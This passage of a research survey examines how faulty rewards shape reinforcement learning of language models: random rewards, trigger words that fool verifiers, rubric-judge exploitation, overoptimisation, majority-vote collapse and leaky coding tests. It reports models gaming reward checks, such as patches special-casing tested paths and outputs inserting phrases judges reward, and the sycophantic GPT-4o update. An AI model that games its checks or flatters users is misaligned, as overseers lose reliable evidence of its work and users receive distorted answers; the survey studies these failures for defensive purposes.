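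Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, argue that neither clipping bias nor contamination fully explains the gains from random rewards. They proved an upper limit on the clipping bias and concluded that it is too weak to provide a useful learning signal, though it makes the model's outputs less varied. They also found gains in Llama and QwQ models, which contamination of Qwen-Math can't explain. They attribute the gains to the strength of the model, because a stronger model writes fewer wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce by chance. This explains well why random rewards do less damage to a stronger model, but less clearly why they improve it, since every answer's random advantage averages to zero.

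Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested all three explanations. They used two copies of OLMo 2, whose developers publish versions saved at many points during training. One copy came from the end of pretraining and scored 2.5 per cent on synthetic arithmetic problems. The other came from slightly later, after the developers had begun adding more carefully selected data, and scored 13.5 per cent. Mao and colleagues trained both copies on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, 16 times each.

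| Copy that wrote the answers | Copy trained | Mean gain (points) | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.7 | 57.0% |

Both copies received rewards for the same wrong answers, so the number of these rewards can't explain why the later copy gained more. Memorised test answers can't be the whole explanation either, because the problems were synthetic. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random text but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem. The best of 32 runs rose from 20.5 to 68.5 per cent. Without the instruction, no run got above 23 per cent. They conclude that random rewards can bring out an ability the model already has but doesn't use reliably, if the prompt calls for it.

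The best runs are far above the averages, which fits random drift, with a few runs happening to reach a useful behaviour. The averages may be positive partly because a model that starts at 13.5 per cent has much more room to rise than to fall. If large gains occur in only a few runs, a small experiment could easily miss them, which might explain why *Reasoning or Memorization?* found none on fresh problems.

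The original gain may also be smaller than reported. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several such papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results for the same models, and found discrepancies. If an experiment measures a model's starting score with an unsuitable prompt, training can appear to teach the model something it could already do. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up from Shao's team, an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 per cent over the default prompt, without any training. Chen and colleagues also cite experiments by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards didn't reliably help and sometimes did harm.

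Most of the experiments use Qwen models, but the random-reward results make these a poor choice for measuring tolerance to noise. If a model can improve with random rewards, its improvement with noisy ones doesn't show that it learned from the correct part of the signal. Training on purely random rewards is a useful control, like the deliberately wrong rewards that Li, Misra and colleagues recommend for offline learning. The two main experiments on random reversals effectively include this control at 50 per cent noise. Training collapsed in Lv and colleagues' experiment, and the average late score in Plesner and colleagues' was below that of the untrained model. The good results at 20 or 30 per cent noise therefore probably reflect the correct verdicts that remained.

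### Adding noise to correct rewards

Wei, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ReDit*, deliberately added noise to speed up training. When all the answers in a group are right, or all are wrong, their rewards are the same and GRPO has no differences to learn from. They therefore added a small amount of zero-mean noise to each reward before calculating the advantages. On average, this matched ordinary GRPO's performance in about a tenth of the steps, and scored about 4 per cent higher after a similar number of steps. They attribute the gains to steadier gradients and wider exploration.

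The noise contains no information about which answers are better. In a group with identical rewards, GRPO's normalisation turns even tiny perturbations into full-sized random advantages, so for those groups the method is the same as training on random rewards. Wei and colleagues ran many of their tests on Qwen2.5-7B and on mathematics, and Mao and colleagues found that this model also responds to random rewards. Some of the speed-up may therefore have the same cause as the gains in *Spurious Rewards*. Adding noise only to groups that contain both right and wrong answers would test this, because the speed-up should shrink if this explanation is right.

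## Experiments: errors that a language model can learn to trigger

Some verifier errors are more dangerous than random flips or wrong answer keys because the model can trigger them on every question, for example by using a particular word. Egashira and colleagues added such errors to an otherwise perfect verifier and tracked the observed and true rewards during training.

### One task, many faulty verifiers

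The task was decimal arithmetic, with sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can generate unlimited sums of this kind and compute each answer exactly. Egashira and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO, then used the perfect verifier to score each model on 500 new sums.

| Error built into the verifier | Qwen3 1.7B | OLMo3 7B |
|---|---|---|
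| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects right answers that lack the marker | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
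| Accepts any output containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors and patterned false negatives lowered Qwen's score by at most 3.4 points. Egashira and colleagues describe the effect of these errors as a delay, which fits OLMo less well. With half of its correct answers rejected, OLMo was still 13.5 points behind after 500 steps. The J law predicts slow progress late in training under false negatives, but the run was too short to show whether OLMo would have caught up.

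A model can learn to avoid false negatives that follow a pattern. In the most extreme case, the verifier rejected every answer written in English, so at first it rejected nearly every answer. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo inserted repetitive words so that the language detector no longer classified its answers as English. Both then learned the arithmetic, but later than usual. But if a verifier rejects every answer to a whole class of questions, the model can't avoid the error and learns nothing from those questions.

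False positives did much more damage. A verifier that accepted near misses was accepting almost every answer by about step 50, which left GRPO with almost nothing to learn from. Accuracy stalled but didn't collapse, because getting close to the right answer still takes mostly correct arithmetic.

The models learned less than even the plateaus suggest. Untrained Qwen scored 53.3 per cent when Egashira and colleagues lowered its sampling temperature, which makes a model choose its most likely words more often. The "Certainly" run therefore ended only 11 points above the untrained model's score at the lower temperature.

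The plateaus and collapses recurred across three random seeds, with two other variants of GRPO, and in a model with 32 billion parameters. Egashira and colleagues also point out that a run can collapse completely even when the false-positive rate starts so low that the J law would predict nearly normal training.

### Conditional advantage

Both trigger words earned the same false reward of 1 every time, but one caused a plateau and the other a collapse because the models behaved differently with each word. Models that learned to write "Certainly!" put it at the start and then worked through the sum as before, while those that learned to write "python" produced something resembling a program and gave an arbitrary number as its output.

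Egashira and colleagues measure this with the *conditional advantage* of a trigger $t$:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|} \sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of outputs that contain the trigger, and $A^*(y)$ is the advantage that output $y$ would have with a perfect verifier. A positive value means that outputs with the trigger are right more often than the model's other answers to the same questions.

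Suppose a model gets 20 per cent of sums right and all sums are equally hard, so the true rewards have a standard deviation of 0.4. If 30 per cent of the outputs containing a certain phrase are right, the phrase has a conditional advantage of $(0.3-0.2)/0.4 = 0.25$. If 15 per cent are right, the conditional advantage is about −0.13.

To test the idea, Egashira and colleagues collected three-word phrases that appeared in 5 to 15 per cent of OLMo's outputs before training. They then trained 51 copies of OLMo, each against a different verifier that accepted any output containing a particular phrase from this set. Four of the runs show the pattern.

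| Phrase | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage tended to produce a plateau, whether they were common or rare. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage caused a collapse, and the model trained on "reason step by" ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage died out, and training went almost as well as with a perfect verifier.

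"Let me verify" died out even though it always earned the full reward. A likely reason is that the false reward reinforces a rare phrase only weakly at first, because few outputs contain it. Meanwhile, the model is learning to add correctly, which discourages the habits that accompany wrong answers. Once most answers earn the reward anyway, using the phrase adds little reward. "Reason step by" was only about twice as common at the start, so a modest difference in a model's initial habits may determine whether training collapses or runs nearly normally. However, each phrase had only one run, and some runs stopped early.

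An unreliable trigger is less harmful. If "python" always earns the reward, a right answer can't earn more. If it works 80 per cent of the time, it earns 0.8 on average, while a right answer earns 1. At 80 per cent, Qwen began to collapse, then started to recover after about 100 steps, but still ended below the clean level. When the trigger worked half the time, the models didn't exploit it.

The outcome also depends on the model. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training, so that fault did not harm it. But accepting near misses made it collapse at every tolerance except the tightest, 0.01 per cent. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the model could already get close to the right answer, so the reward provided little incentive to improve.

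Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar pattern on open-ended tasks. A language-model judge scored each response against a *rubric*, a list of criteria, and a second judge added a bonus of 0.5 for a chosen feature, such as self-praise. They tried four features on each of two data sets. The model exploited the bonus in six of the eight cases, starting between steps 68 and 478.

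The model first exploited features that were already associated with good responses. On instruction-following tasks, the odds that a response contained certain favoured words were 1.09 times as high for successful responses as for unsuccessful ones, and the model began exploiting those words at step 116. For self-praise, the odds ratio was 0.53, and the model began exploiting it at step 478. The order was the same on medical questions, though there were only six cases in all. A flaw that the model discovered late could still do harm. On a medical benchmark, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus, and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise.

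*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) shows which previously published judge flaws a model exploits when it trains against a given judge, so that engineers can screen judges before training.

### A smaller error region that does more harm

Egashira and colleagues also tested verifiers that accept near misses only above or only below the right answer, rather than on both sides as they normally would. This halves the accepted range, so the verifier makes fewer mistakes at the start and has a higher $J$. But training went worse, especially for OLMo, and could collapse where the two-sided verifier produced only a plateau.

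Suppose the right answer is 100 and the model's mistakes scatter by a few units in either direction. If the verifier accepts anything from 90 to 110, aiming for 100 is safest, and the wrongly rewarded answers lie equally on both sides, so they don't push the model in either direction. If the verifier accepts only 100 to 110, a model that aims for 100 loses the reward on about half of its mistakes, while one that aims for 105 rarely does. An exact 100 still earns the full reward, but a model that can't yet calculate exactly does better by overestimating. This agrees with Egashira and colleagues' interpretation that one-sided verifier errors push the model towards over- or underestimation.

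### Alternating with a trusted verifier

Egashira and colleagues also tested whether occasional use of the perfect verifier would prevent a plateau or a collapse. Using it on every tenth step largely turned the plateaus into delays. At that rate, the "python" run still collapsed, only a little more slowly, and preventing the collapse required the perfect verifier on every second step.

In most cases the models kept producing the trigger, and the faulty verifier eventually accepted every output. This helps explain why alternation works. Once every answer in a group earns a reward of 1, the faulty verifier's steps have no effect, and the model learns only from the trusted steps. With one trusted step in ten, 500 steps provide about 50 useful ones. "Python" presumably needed more trusted steps because the habit displaced correct reasoning faster than so few of them could restore it.

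Trusted verdicts on a tenth of the steps may be affordable even when each verdict is expensive. But an engineer who doesn't know which errors a verifier makes can't tell in advance whether a tenth will be enough.

### From learned reward models to rubric judges

Researchers had measured a rise and fall in true performance before RLVR became common. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied language models trained on scores from a learned model of human preferences. Human ratings were too expensive for the many measurements needed, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller proxy models on the gold model's comparisons between pairs of responses, then trained language models on the proxies' scores.

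The gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising, a pattern known as *overoptimisation*. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in gold score under reinforcement learning followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. According to this formula, the whole gain has disappeared by the time the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. Larger proxies and more preference data delayed the decline. A KL penalty didn't raise the gold score attainable at a given divergence, and its effect resembled stopping the run early.

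If true quality and the proxy's errors were independent and normally distributed, the gold score would rise more slowly but never drop, which agrees with Kwa and colleagues' result for light-tailed errors. Gao and colleagues conclude that the errors must have a different distribution or that another mechanism is involved, such as the model finding outputs that the proxy misjudges.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, updated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They asked how far it is worth optimising with a given amount of preference data. In a simplified model, they proved that the gain in true reward is at most roughly

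$$\sigma \sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \ln(pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality, $K$ is the KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the chance that a given response is relevant to a prompt. The data reveal nothing about responses that appear in no comparison, so the best a model can do is choose the best of the rest. The best of $n$ draws from a bell curve lies about $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ standard deviations above the average, which is where the logarithm comes from.

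More data therefore allow very little extra optimisation. With $p = 1$, going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the useful KL divergence from about 7 to 14 and raises the maximum gain by only 41 per cent. The predicted form fitted the measurements closely. The experiments selected or reweighted responses instead of running reinforcement learning, so they don't show whether training itself would be stable.

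For open-ended tasks, many engineers now use a language model to grade each response against a rubric. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions using a cheap judge. Periodically, they had a stronger judge that cost 20 times as much grade the same responses. The score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while the score from the cheap judge climbed to 72 per cent. On science questions, the score from the stronger judge fell from 67.5 to about 46 per cent.

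Yang and colleagues' remedy removes a random 30 to 50 per cent of the rubric's criteria at each step, so that no single criterion always earns reward. The science runs then ended near 53 per cent, still 16 to 18 points below their peaks. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have kept a much higher score, but finding the peak requires the expensive judge.

Training with a better judge can help, but it also makes the result harder to check. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), training on ordinary judges reproduced Gao and colleagues' pattern, whereas training on judges that reason before scoring produced high scores from the gold judge. But Gupta and Joshi note that these models had learned to fool the gold judge too, and their outputs won 89.6 per cent of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark. A high gold score is weak evidence of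 quality if the gold judge shares the training judge's flaws.

### Rewarding the majority vote

If no answer key exists, a model can supply its own reward. It answers a question several times, and each answer that matches the most common one earns 1. These rewards can be accurate at first, even when the most common answer is often wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which the most common answer was right for only 37 per cent of questions, but 92 per cent of the rewards were correct. When the most common answer was wrong, most of the wrong answers differed from it, so they correctly earned nothing.

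Training then erodes this accuracy. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 maths problems. Majority voting initially matched or beat training with correct labels, but later its reward kept rising while accuracy on competition problems fell. Gupta and Joshi report that in one run the share of correct rewards dropped from about 80 to 48 per cent within about 260 steps. He, Zuo and colleagues tuned the settings extensively, but even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

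For a single question, if a KL penalty has weight $\beta$ and each round of training runs to completion, every round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, an answer that starts at 40 per cent rises to 64, 83 and 93 per cent in three rounds. Real updates are smaller, but they also favour the majority answer, whether it is right or wrong. When He and colleagues trained on 25 problems one at a time, using a related reward for confidence, the model's preferred answer changed between right and wrong on only three of them.

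Other rewards for confidence failed in different ways. Rewarding the total probability of an answer made answers shorter, because every extra word lowers that probability. Rewarding low average uncertainty per word led to repetition, because repeated words are easy to predict.

Collapse also depended on the number of training problems. Over 600 steps, models trained on 32 or 128 problems remained stable, while models trained on 512 or more collapsed. He et al. suggest that a small set changes the model's behaviour only locally. This would explain why training on few problems does limited damage, but not why training on more problems makes a model worse.

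Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, published in October, offers an explanation. Problems share parameters, and some changes to those parameters push all answers the same way, for example towards a favourite number. With $N$ problems, what is specific to one problem receives only $1/N$ of the training signal, while a shared parameter receives a signal from every problem. A chance imbalance in the shared parameter can therefore grow before the individual problems have settled on their own answers. In a simplified model, collapse begins at roughly

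$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 \ln[F^\star/F(a)]}$$

problems. Here $\delta$ is the size of the initial imbalance, and $\lambda$ measures how strongly the shared parameter moves each answer. $F(a)$ is the speed at which a problem with initial confidence $a$ reinforces its own majority, and $F^\star$ is the highest such speed.

With two possible answers and three votes per question, a shared push grows only while the model gives its preferred answer to the problems less than 79 per cent of the time, so it should not grow in more confident models. Ding's simulations confirmed this and found a threshold of about 536 problems for one choice of settings. Doubling $\lambda$ cut the threshold to about a fifth of that number.

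Ding also trained a small neural network to compare the sums of two groups of digits. A design that cancelled the shared direction never collapsed, and collapses returned when Ding added a shared parameter back. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but the theory did not predict collapses well. Predictions made from the network before training were right in 71 per cent of cases, no more often than predicting a collapse every time. A bonus for varying answers across problems stopped the network from giving the same answer to everything, but accuracy still fell to chance because the answers settled into a different pattern unrelated to the task.

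In November, Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, analysed how large a bonus for rare answers must be to keep a model from settling on one answer to a single question. If one answer leads and the rest are equally likely, the bonus needs a weight above

$$\frac{1}{\ln(G-1)}$$

where $G$ is the number of answers in a group. For 16 answers this is 0.37. The calculation assumes that the bonus is part of the reward before GRPO divides by the group's spread, and a bonus added afterwards has to be two to three times larger. Raising the sampling temperature changes how quickly the model collapses but not whether it does.

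On MATH-500, a bonus above the threshold prevented collapse. Compared with majority voting alone, the model was more likely to get at least one of 32 attempts right, but less likely to get a single attempt right. Hwang and Hwang proved that a bonus that treats all answers alike preserves their ranking, so it can't correct a wrong majority.

Correcting a wrong majority requires outside information, though a little may be enough. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which correct labels for 20 per cent of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose which problems to label, but not when the 20 per cent were random.

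## Measurements of real reward channels and reports from real training runs

In the experiments described so far, researchers usually chose the errors themselves. To measure how often a real reward channel is wrong, they have to compare its rewards with a more careful check, such as human review, a stronger model or a much larger set of tests. This check also makes mistakes, so measured error rates are estimates.

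The kind of error a reward channel makes depends largely on what it compares. Programs that match an answer to a key err mostly by rejecting right answers. Language-model judges more often err by accepting wrong ones, and test suites make both kinds of error.

### Answer-matching programs

The simplest verifier for mathematics extracts the final answer and compares it with an answer key. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three widely used programs that do this on problems from four training sets. GPT-4o supplied the reference labels, which closely matched those of human annotators. When the programs accepted an answer from a strong reasoning model, they were right more than 99 per cent of the time. But they rejected 14 per cent of its correct answers on average, and one program rejected 53 per cent on general science questions. Programs with fixed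 rules can easily fail to match equivalent answers, such as 180 minutes and 3 hours.

Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5 per cent of which were right. This is compatible with the 14 per cent figure, which is the share of right answers that were rejected. For example, if a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, a program that rejects 14 per cent of right answers will reject about 11 of them along with the 20 wrong answers, so about 36 per cent of its rejections will be mistakes.

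Many of these mistakes have little to do with mathematics. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 correct answers without changing their meaning and ran them through four checkers, which accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 per cent of them. The lowest figure came from a software library that accepted 79.9 per cent in its default configuration. In that configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93 per cent of the failures, and even a full stop after the answer could cause a correct answer to be rejected.

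The rewrites don't show how often such failures occur in training, because models use some formats more than others. When Xin replayed about 25,000 real groups of eight answers through four other checkers, the choice of checker rarely mattered. Between any two of them, at most 0.83 per cent of groups contained an answer whose advantage changed sign.

One checker in the rewriting test also produced regular false positives because it accepted any number within 0.01 per cent of the key. Among answers that were off by one, it accepted all of those with a key of 10,000 or more and none of those with a smaller key, for an average false-positive rate of 16 per cent. A tolerance this tight may do little harm in training, since it was the only one at which Egashira and colleagues' instruction-trained Qwen model did not collapse.

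False negatives appear to reduce performance only modestly. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with a matching program alone, then with the same program plus a small language model that reviewed its rejections. The average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 41.0 to 55.0 with the program alone and to 57.3 with the reviewer. Under the J law, such a gap should eventually close, but longer training did not close it, possibly because the rejections were not random. The program can reject every right answer to a question because of how the answer key is written.

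### Test suites

A test suite can check only the behaviour its writers thought to test. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, measured the resulting false positives on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks from open-source software. Language models wrote patches (code changes) meant to pass the tests without fixing the bug. Rajan then ran each passing patch and the original human fix on the same extra inputs.

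| Model writing the patches | Tasks accepting a patch that behaves differently from the original fix | Tasks where the difference appears on an input the task describes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |

The last column is stronger evidence of a wrong patch, because two valid fixes can differ on cases the task doesn't specify. Rajan tested only 49 tasks, and the results depend heavily on the model. They measure how many tasks a determined attacker can exploit, not how often ordinary training rewards a wrong patch.

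Rajan examined the data used to train SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model. Its developers had kept 5,016 recorded attempts because they passed their tests. Rajan compared 873 of the submitted patches with the original fixes, leaving out identical patches. In 19.4 per cent of cases, the patch and the original fix gave different results on an input that the task described, but many of the differences were harmless. A language model reviewed the differences and judged 6.9 per cent of the 873 patches to be wrong fixes. One of these contained a special case for the exact path that the test checked. A review by a second model put the range at 6.4 to 10.5 per cent, but no person checked the labels. In another public training set, the share was 5.4 per cent.

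These figures are shares of accepted patches, so they are not false-positive rates either. If the tests accept 40 of every 100 attempts, 7 per cent of those are wrong, and the tests reject no correct patches, then about 3 of the 63 wrong patches pass. The false-positive rate is then between 4 and 5 per cent.

Reward errors can have little effect on training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* compared small models trained on short Python problems using the original tests, about three per problem, with models trained on the same problems using a separate set of about 105 tests per problem. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points, but on new problems the first model family scored only 0.20 points lower after training with them than after training with the larger set. An audit found that about 48 per cent of the supposed false positives were in fact wrong programs.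 The untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs. The experiment used models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 400 training steps, so a stronger model or a longer run might have behaved differently.

Test suites also reject correct programs. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the tasks. In 35.5 per cent, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One task's tests, for example, required a particular function name that wasn't in the instructions. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that weren't in the instructions.

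OpenAI chose these tasks because they were hard, so the 59.4 per cent rate does not apply to the whole set. But even if all the other tasks were sound, the faulty ones would make up about 16 per cent of the 500. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a later OpenAI audit, estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a successor benchmark, were broken. The faults included tests that were too strict and tests that were too weak.

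Whether tests reject correct patches or accept wrong ones depends on how people or models wrote them. Programmers write tests to check one particular change, so the tests can demand details of that change and miss other faults. Tests written to catch cheating can be too strict. When Rajan had a language model write extra tests to block wrong patches, 61.9 per cent of those tests rejected the original fix.

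### Model judges and human raters

Language-model judges can recognise equivalent answers that fixed rules miss, but they are also more likely to accept wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi collected error rates from several experiments, and the last column of this table shows Youden's J calculated from those rates.

| Reward channel | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|
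| Matching program, MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language-model judge, MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B reward model, mathematics | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |
| Weak rubric judge, medicine | 10.3% | 6.8% | 0.83 |
| Weak rubric judge, science | 19.8% | 4.4% | 0.76 |

The rows can't be ranked fairly because they use different answers and reference labels. For the rubric judges, the reference labels came from a panel of stronger models. For AceMath, the wrong answers were right answers that had been deliberately altered, which may be easier to catch than a model's own mistakes. AceMath also shows that not every model judge leans towards accepting answers.

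All five values of J are well above zero, so the J law would predict steady learning from any of these channels if the errors were random. But some judges can be misled by text that has nothing to do with the question, and a model can learn to produce that text. Huang and colleagues saw this happen with a judge they had trained to check answers. On answers that the matching program had rejected, this training raised the share of right answers the judge recognised from 49 to 62 per cent. It also made the judge's acceptances more reliable. Yet about 450 steps into reinforcement learning with this judge, the observed reward surged, while GPT-4o's assessment of the model being trained began to diverge from it and later fell steeply. The original, less accurate judge caused no such divergence.

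Accuracy on a fixed set of answers therefore doesn't show whether a judge will remain reliable during training. In the same series of experiments, a judge that gave its verdict without first writing out any reasoning stayed within 0.4 percentage points of GPT-4o's assessment throughout. Larger judges were usually harder to mislead.

Agreement among human raters depends on the task. Huang and colleagues asked people whether mathematical answers matched the key, and the human labels agreed with GPT-4o's at a kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Xin reports perfect agreement between two annotators on 200 answers, but warns that this is unusually high for a task that includes ambiguous cases.

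Judging whether a programming task is fair leaves more room for disagreement. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, OpenAI had five engineers review each suspect task, and they marked 249 as broken. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, marked 200. The engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1 per cent. OpenAI doesn't say how often the engineers disagreed with one another.

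Disagreement alone doesn't reveal whether raters slip at random or apply different standards, and raters who agree perfectly can still share the same mistake.

### Clustered and shifting errors

Most formulas for right-or-wrong rewards treat each verdict as a separate draw, but errors within a GRPO group are correlated. Xin uses a standard formula from survey statistics to calculate how many independent verdicts $n$ correlated ones are worth:

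$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation. A partial run with a larger Qwen model gave a correlation of 0.66, up from 0.53 for the smaller one, which makes eight verdicts worth about 1.4. Different judges also make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which nine leading models carried about as much information as two independent votes, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44. Adding judges to a panel therefore removes much less error than it would if they erred independently.

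Errors in test suites concentrate on particular tasks. Before training, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* sampled 16 programs per task and flagged tasks where the original tests accepted a program that the larger test set rejected. During training, the false-positive share was 43.8 percentage points higher on the flagged tasks than on the others.

Error rates can also change with the answers being graded. Huang and colleagues found that a matching program rejected correct answers more often when they came from stronger models. Those models solve harder problems, whose answers are often more complicated and can be written in more ways.

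A judge may also miss more of a stronger model's mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a judge without an answer key rejected 68 per cent of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17 per cent from a stronger one. Even if the judge never rejected a right answer, its J would fall from 0.68 to 0.17. The experiment compared different models, so it doesn't show that the same drop happens within a training run.

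Reward errors can become more common during training, but the evidence doesn't show that this is inevitable. In one run that Gupta and Joshi describe, a weak judge scored medical responses against a rubric, and the undeserved share of its newly awarded credits grew from 39 to 65 per cent as training went on. A stronger judge showed no such trend, and false positives from leaky Python tests didn't increase either.

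### A boat that circled for points

Audits matter because the information available during this kind of training is not, in general, enough to detect wrongly accepted answers, as Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. Engineers need outside evidence of correctness, which in several well-known cases came from someone noticing odd behaviour.

The best-known early example is in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Dario Amodei and Jack Clark. They trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, and wanted it to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats. They rewarded it with the game's score, which came from hitting targets along the route. In a passage reprinted by the AI Incident Database, they say they had assumed the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it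 could turn in a circle and keep hitting the same targets.

DeepMind (2020) treats the targets as an example of *reward shaping*, which means giving an agent extra rewards on the way to a goal. Extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged if they are *potential-based*. To design them, an engineer gives each state a number $\Phi(s)$, such as progress along the course, and pays $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ for a move from $s$ to $s'$. Over $T$ steps, the discounted payments add up to

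$$\gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

which depends only on where the agent starts, where it ends and how long it takes. If progress is never negative, a loop back to the starting point earns nothing without discounting and no more than that with it. The targets in CoastRunners paid out on every lap of the lagoon.

The boat example shows that a score can look reasonable to experienced researchers and still reward the wrong behaviour, but one example can't show how often designers make this mistake.

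### User ratings and GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mixture of rewards meant to favour responses that are correct, helpful, safe and popular. The update it describes added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

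A made-up example shows how changing the weights could change which answer scores higher. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 1 and a flattering one 0.8, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings have a weight of 20 per cent, the honest answer scores 0.90 and the flattering one 0.82. At 40 per cent, the honest answer scores 0.80 and the flattering one 0.84. The flattering answer scores higher whenever ratings have more than a third of the weight.

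Checks before the launch did not stop the update. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and its other behaviour tests generally looked good. It also tried the model on a small number of users, but that trial measured much the same thing as the new reward: whether people liked the responses. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the trial results were positive. The company recognised the problem after monitoring usage and user feedback for two days.

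The case is good evidence that a reward and the test meant to check it can share a flaw. It is weaker evidence of how much the ratings contributed, because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI's analysis doesn't compare versions trained with and without the new reward. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gave only one cause, too much focus on short-term feedback.

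### Rewards whose effects spread

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives more detailed evidence on a more harmless case, investigating why the company's models had started to mention goblins and gremlins so often. Users had complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly familiar in conversation, and a safety researcher who had noticed the two words asked colleagues to include them in a check of verbal habits. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent after GPT-5.1 launched.

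The main clue was a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. It produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of the goblin mentions, so Nerdy responses averaged almost 80 times as many mentions as other responses. OpenAI had trained this personality with a reward intended to encourage a playful style. Its researchers compared outputs for the same tasks and found that, in 76.2 per cent of the data sets, this reward tended to score those with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher.

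The habit also spread to responses without the Nerdy personality, where mentions rose by nearly the same proportion during training. This can happen because a neural network uses many of the same parameters in every situation. OpenAI also found creature words in examples used to train GPT-5.5. It suspects that a rewarded habit appears in a model's outputs, and that later training on those outputs strengthens the habit. The parallel rise fits this explanation, but OpenAI doesn't report a run that removed only the Nerdy reward.

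OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward from training. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then and still showed the habit, so the company added an instruction to suppress it in Codex, its coding tool.

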